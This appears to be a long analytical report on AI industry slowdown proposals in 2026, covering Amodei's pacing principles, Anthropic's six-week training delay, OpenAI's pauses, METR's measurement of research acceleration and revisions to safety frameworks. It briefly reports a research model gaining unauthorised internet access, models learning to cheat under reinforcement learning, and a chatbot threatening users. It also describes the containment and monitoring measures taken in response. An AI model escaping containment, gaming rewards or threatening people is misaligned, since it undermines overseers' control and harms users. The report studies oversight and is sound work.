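The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk replied an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That may be true of the 2026 appeals, but Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, as Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right*.

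Only Altman made a promise in his reply, saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale is costly, although outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about safety. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without committing their companies to anything. The endorsement was still a change of position for Musk, whose company had been absent from the first lists of signatories in July.

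David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to start pacing without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. His test is fair whatever his motives, because the companies would have to bind themselves to pass it. Altman partly accepted it, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

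President Trump rejected the idea within two days and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech complained on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended what they had endorsed.

### Five principles and a 14-day wait

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, describe them in detail:

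1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model. The government can block releases, and also training and internal use, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
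4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this wait.
5. The law paces the whole industry. If a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching gains in safety and security, the company may not train or deploy it.

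The biggest change since June is that the rules now cover what happens inside the company. A model can help build its successor months before any customer sees it, so a law that governed only releases would not cover recursive self-improvement.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that obey the law to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They count in favour of Amodei's sincerity, because a company that only wanted convenient rules would prefer a weak federal law that overrode the states and limited its liability. OpenAI repeated the call for guardrails the same day, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

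This time Anthropic also accepted a limit on its own capability work. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. But 14 days is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Parekh notes that Amodei calls his company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

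### Pacing and pausing

Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. A pause stops a category of work altogether, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an older essay from AI Impacts, distinguishes between slowing progress in general, moving people and money to less risky work, and halting categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Amodei's proposals mostly fall under the first two, and the superintelligence statement is a call for the third.

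Pacing can delay a company as much as a pause. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, or six in two years. If it pauses for six months and then resumes its old pace, it will finish four models in those two years and be halfway through a fifth. If it instead spends six months on each model, it will also finish four. The pause gives everyone one long stretch in which no stronger model arrives, while pacing gives researchers two extra months with each new model.

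Which is better depends on what the time is for. Amodei wants to use it to study models. His main objection to the 2023 pause letter is that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The letter proposed that companies and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. Amodei's embedded evaluators are much like those auditors, so he has come closer to the letter than his criticism of it suggests.

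Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to make time for diplomacy and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. A pause is a better signal than a change of pace because another government can see it more easily.

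Calls for pacing need to specify a number, because a company that took one extra week over each model could call that pacing. The proposed numbers differ widely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed law would start with two or three months, and Anthropic has adopted two weeks. AI Futures Project also discusses limits based on a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It concedes that all of these are imperfect proxies for how dangerous the models are.

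Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The delays are modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait for the new one. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

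Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In the same essay he said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Parekh reports an estimate from Part 2 that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so American companies can't gain the time Amodei wants by pacing alone unless the lead grows or China slows down too. He hopes to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protecting models from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs.

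Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Pacing could be enough if Amodei is right, but if alignment takes a decade, pacing would only delay the same danger by a few months.

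### What the appeals changed

The effect of these letters and papers is easiest to trace in public debate, because people quote what influences them. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament cited the pause letter when they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on AI. The members shared some of the letter's concerns but thought parts of it alarmist, so a letter can be useful even to people who would not sign it. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September. The phrase in the title of Amodei's September 2026 essay came from the July 2026 staff letter.

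The effect on institutions is harder to establish. The 2015 grants are the clearest case, because a signatory paid for them within days and the money went to the kind of research the letter had asked for. In June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced the first global summit on AI safety, and that November it founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The timing is consistent with influence, but the institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce announced in April. The pause letter had come out only a month earlier, which left little time to plan such a programme in response. ChatGPT had also been a sensation for months, and ministers would have been paying attention to AI without any letter.

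The same difficulty applies to 2026. After Trump rejected pacing, the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, by Amodei's account, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's essay may have contributed, but so may the hacking incidents, Coxon's resignation and the approach of congressional elections at a time when AI was unpopular.

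Many people shape a law, so a single appeal rarely decides the outcome. In June 2025 Amodei wrote an op-ed in the *New York Times* against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Less than four weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many state governors and attorneys general had also fought the proposal, and senators had more reason to listen to them than to Amodei. In December 2023, nine months after the pause letter, European legislators agreed on duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models, but the member states had already proposed rules for such models in 2022. Amodei's five principles need an act of Congress, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that Trump would veto any AI regulation that Democrats passed.

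Release dates give the strongest support to the claim that letters achieve nothing. In May 2023, seven weeks into the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini. In Google's own tests, the largest version later beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he said so while criticising the letter, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had planned to start sooner.

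In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his five principles, and he was not responding to anyone's letter. He could carry out part of his own appeal, as very few of the 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter could.

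## Pauses, delays and withheld models

Companies have held back AI models several times since 2019, usually for weeks or months and mostly because they feared misuse. In 2026 they also began to pause or postpone training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, and Anthropic put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. How much such a decision reveals about a company depends on what the company delayed and for how long, what it lost by waiting, and whether it would have waited anyway.

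### Models held back before 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text. It published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model and withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it did not sell GPT-2. The delay kept such a model from the public for only about six months, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

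OpenAI held back GPT-4 for almost as long, for a mixture of reasons. It finished the initial training in August 2022 and released the model on 14 March 2023. In between, it had more than 50 outside experts probe the model for dangers and trained it to refuse harmful requests. That training also made GPT-4 easier to sell, so OpenAI might have done much of it anyway. Some of the public could use the model before its release, through a chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. The chatbot quickly became notorious for insulting and threatening its users.

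Anthropic's first delay may have been the most expensive. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a post from March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of a public release. ChatGPT came out that November and became very popular, while Claude reached the public only the following March. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", and the 2022 delay is the best example. An earlier launch might have won Anthropic much of the market that OpenAI took, or few people might have noticed it, because Anthropic was then a small company that had never sold anything.

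A much shorter delay, in February 2025, is easier to judge because a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek describes who decided and why. According to the profile, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help someone create a biological weapon. They offered to work through the night and finish testing within 72 hours. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

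Under Anthropic's rules, set before the tests, a worse result would have meant stronger safeguards, a deliberately weakened model or no release. Amodei, the chief executive, gave the testers time to look for such a result. This delayed the launch by only a few days, but Anthropic accepted the delay before it knew how the tests would turn out. Amodei called it "painful", as rivals were rushing out models and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

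### Tests that got shorter

Competition has also discouraged delays. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Employees told the newspaper that the company had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

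The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to examine some of OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Such tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but they mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of, and they are a poor substitute for a person who spends weeks trying things out.

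The public record probably makes companies look more patient than they are, because they usually announce their delays, while shortened tests become public only through leaks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

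The general public waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It is a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. If other developers needed seven months to catch up, the restriction gave defenders less than a third of the head start Anthropic could have given them. The company gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model, although it may have needed some of that time anyway to build the safeguards and find enough computing power.

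This was a real restriction with a plausible cost, but it was mainly meant to prevent misuse. It also did not necessarily slow capability work, because Anthropic's own researchers could keep using the model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses, which followed the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, interrupted capability work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. A pause in reinforcement learning does not stop pretraining, but it does interrupt a kind of post-training that rewards high scores and so can teach a model to cheat.

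The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November the company described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced reviews before a model moves from research into wider use.

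The September pause is the clearest known case of a company halting frontier training because it had lost some control over a model. It was also close to unavoidable. Even a company that cared nothing for public safety would have stopped until it found the fault, because a second incident could have ruined the business. The pause began eight days after Altman endorsed the call for pacing in Amodei's essay, but the incident alone is enough to explain it.

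Outsiders can't easily tell how much the 11 days cost OpenAI. The bill was large if the company left thousands of expensive chips idle, but it may have lost very little if it lent them to the teams that serve customers.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei said Anthropic delayed its next model without any such emergency. He also said that no credible concern about a possible incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is now due to start in January instead of November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. It plans to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief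 would need to copy the model.

Anthropic took two separate steps, though some headlines described the news as a pause in releases. It put off the training run, and it also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported. The release pause lasts until the company has improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. It is therefore about misuse, like the Mythos restriction, while the training delay is partly about alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some launches have already slipped.

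Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models), according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). More than 100 others are now following, including several senior leaders of capability work. A hundred people are only about 2% of the 5,567 employees whom Andrew Trask counted on LinkedIn in July, but probably a much larger share of those who know how to build a frontier model. They are also more than double the 40 technical safety staff that the 2025 list of organisations gave for Anthropic, although some of those transferred will work on security and misuse. Unlike hiring new safety researchers, transferring people also slows down the capability teams. Anthropic's 14-day wait before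 it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is a smaller step.

Anthropic slowed down a little by itself when it delayed the training run, though no rule forced it to. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive explained then that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In October, a month before the delay, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market prospectus that it would admit embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only along with the rest of the industry.

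### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is nearly half that lead.

The financial cost looks modest. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, six weeks without it would cost just under $800 million, about 0.6% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand before it sold shares to the public. The greater danger for the company is that customers move to a better model from OpenAI or Google and don't come back.

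Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that analysts might consider a listed Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. We can't tell from one day's trading how much of the rise was due to the delay. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which the company had not confirmed and some experts thought overblown. The rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, but Amodei could not have counted on it when he decided to delay.

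Shareholders also have little power to prevent a delay, though they can sell their shares if they dislike it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance investors' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can generally appoint a majority of the directors.

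This structure makes it easier for Anthropic than for most listed companies to delay for safety reasons. Because it gives executives so much protection from shareholders, they also can't easily use the common excuse that shareholders pushed them to go ahead.

Anthropic might have started in January anyway, because large training runs depend on new chips, tested code and prepared data, any of which can be late. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all fallen behind schedule on their biggest models. Anthropic also had reasons to look cautious. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A company can respond to such pressure by really delaying a run, or by giving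 a safety reason for a delay it needed anyway. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help settle this by confirming whether the chips, code and data were ready in November.

### Why a later start need not mean an equally later release

Pretraining is only one of several steps between deciding to build a model and releasing it. After pretraining, a company still has to post-train the model, test it and build safeguards, and it can often make up lost time before release.

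A developer can recover part of a six-week delay by using more computing power. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year, or about 17% in six weeks. If available computing power grows as fast as spending, and a training run gets its full share of the increase, a run that would take 12 weeks on the machines available in November would take just over 10 weeks in January. The model would then be ready a little more than four weeks late instead of six. Researchers can also use the wait to improve the training method, so that the run needs less computing power or produces a better model.

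The delay might not affect the release date. Suppose the model would have been ready in April, but Anthropic could not finish its misuse classifiers before June. A six-week delay would move the model's completion to May or early June, and customers would still get it in June. The slowest chain of tasks determines the release date, and pretraining may not be part of that chain.

The release could also slip by more than six weeks, because Anthropic may extend the delay in January and the loss of more than 100 people from capability teams could slow the work after that. The six-week figure is therefore not a prediction of how much later the next Claude will arrive.

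Existing models can also keep improving in the meantime, because post-training works on models that are already pretrained. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to begin pretraining its successor. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

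### METR's measurement of the pace

Amodei announced the delay less than four weeks after outside researchers had found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

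The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or it may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

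*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and its staff found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That aim makes sense both for a company that wants the industry to slow down and for one that wants to stay ahead. METR could freely publish its general conclusions and list the kinds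 of evidence it could not discuss, which is more than outsiders usually get.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts had differed before. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company put its central estimate just below two and added that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

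Anthropic's safety framework also uses a factor of two. It sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Constantin writes that Anthropic said it had met this threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" it, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, thinks from reading the report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

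Cotra also estimates how much more research labour a doubling implies. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her best guess to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

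Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a pause in public releases would not affect the main source of acceleration, which is the internal use of models.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's plea for a slowdown. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that he ignored his own advice, because nearly all of the year that METR measured came before his essay of 12 September. In that essay, he gave this acceleration as a reason to slow down. The filing is more awkward for him, because he now wants the law to limit what his company has described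 to investors as essential. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals.

### How much progress the pauses cost

By September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, a pause that stops all progress for n days prevents a gain of 14 × n/365 points. The last column of the table doubles the rate to allow for an acceleration like the one METR found.

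| Pause | Length | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning, August | 14 days | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, start of the next pretraining run | 6 weeks | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gaining five points took a little over four months at the old rate, so this release raised the record by about three times as much as a complete six-week standstill would have held it back. The gain is larger than anything in the table, even at the doubled rate.

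The comparison is rough. Anthropic had been working towards those five points for months, so they did not all appear on 9 November. The index also does not measure danger. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, the doubled rate is too high for the industry as a whole. On the other hand, the table assumes that nothing else improved during each pause, which was not true of any pause.

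METR's estimate can also be used to gauge the size of Anthropic's delay. If the company did no capability work for six weeks of a year, its pace over that year would fall from 2.0 to about 1.8 times the old rate. It would have to stop that work for six months to return to the old rate.

The transfer of staff may matter more for alignment than the delay. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, but if they stay in their new jobs for a year, they will do 100. How much of that goes to alignment depends on how many of them Anthropic assigns to security and misuse filters instead.

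## Written safety commitments and whether they bind

The leading AI companies have published many safety promises since 2023, including the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep, such as running tests and publishing results, and have softened or abandoned those that could have stopped them from building a model.

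### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company writes down what it will do if its models become dangerous. It specifies a dangerous ability, the evidence that would show a model has it, the safeguards or halt that would follow, and who has the power to decide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research.

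Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed requires more than doubling the yearly gain, because gains in AI multiply. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. A year at double speed must deliver two such years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

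For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and a public risk report reviewed by an outsider. It publishes a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

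At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust that can appoint most of its members. Both must approve the risk report only if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. Under OpenAI's similar *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At both companies, the executives responsible for growth also decide how much risk is acceptable.

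Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a powerful model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

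Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Amodei describes the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and few people would vouch for the safety of all of them, so neither promise probably covers Anthropic's current situation.

According to Constantin, Anthropic has said that it met the automated research threshold. Under the policy, an outsider must then review any risk report with important redactions, but crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

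### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to test their models with outside help, share information about risks, protect model weights, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. None of the eight required a company to hold back a model.

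Anthropic went further that September with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. OpenAI's first framework, published in December, barred it from releasing a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards and required it to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

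Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, this is the industry's broadest promise to stop. But each company chose its own threshold, and nobody had the power to punish a company that broke its commitment. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, promised a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline too.

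### Tighter and looser revisions

Companies have revised their frameworks many times since then. The table lists the changes that matter most for alignment and for the promise to stop. The entries for Anthropic come from its policy's changelog, except the February 2026 entry, which comes from the policy's introduction and main text. Anthropic usually gives reasons for its changes.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect | Company's reason |
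|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Looser | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of the safeguards may depend on whether rivals adopt similar ones | Looser | One company's safeguards protect society little if others have none |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | No longer promises to define tests for the next danger level before reaching the current one | Looser | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
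| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Looser | The rival's release would have changed the risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect this risk |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds models that might resist human control, and reviews before some large-scale internal use | Tighter | More capable models bring new risks |
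| February 2026 | Anthropic | Conditional promises replace the promise to pause alone; regular risk reports begin | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Its trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the changelog |

Within about a year, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. They argue that a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer, which is a serious concern. Promises that depend on rivals can work well if each company can check that the others are keeping theirs. But Anthropic's promise applies only once every relevant competitor can already make a strong case for safety, so it will not start a slowdown. OpenAI attached more conditions to its exemption, saying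 it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce publicly that it was relaxing a safeguard, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The timing of some changes is awkward for Anthropic. It excluded insiders from its security standard eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. On 10 February 2026, it reported that its newest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in a complete rewrite of the policy, it dropped the promise to pause alone, as its models were getting close to a level where that promise might have mattered. This does not prove that Anthropic was trying to escape its own rule, because a complete rewrite takes longer than two weeks to prepare.

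Even people who want strong safeguards disagree about the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says one goal of the policies was to create "forcing functions". If a company could not train a stronger model until it had certain protections, it would hurry to build them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic who works on AI policy, objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

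GovAI is right that an empty promise can mislead people. But the old promise would have given Anthropic's safety staff something to cite in arguments with executives, even if the executives might have overruled them. The new policy gives the staff more information to use in those arguments, because Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risks of a Critical-level model while still developing it, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The pause is consistent with that rule, but that summer's hacking incidents might have led to a pause under any rules.

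### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after Sutskever and Leike left. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20%. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

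Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have received only a small share of the company's computing power. The promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, though many people understood it as a fifth of everything the company had. Suppose the secured supply was 100 units a year, and OpenAI's total supply then doubled annually. Over four years the company would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. If the team received a fifth of the original 100 units once, it would get 20 units, or 1.3% of the total. If it received that amount in each of the four years, it would get 80 units, or 5.3%.

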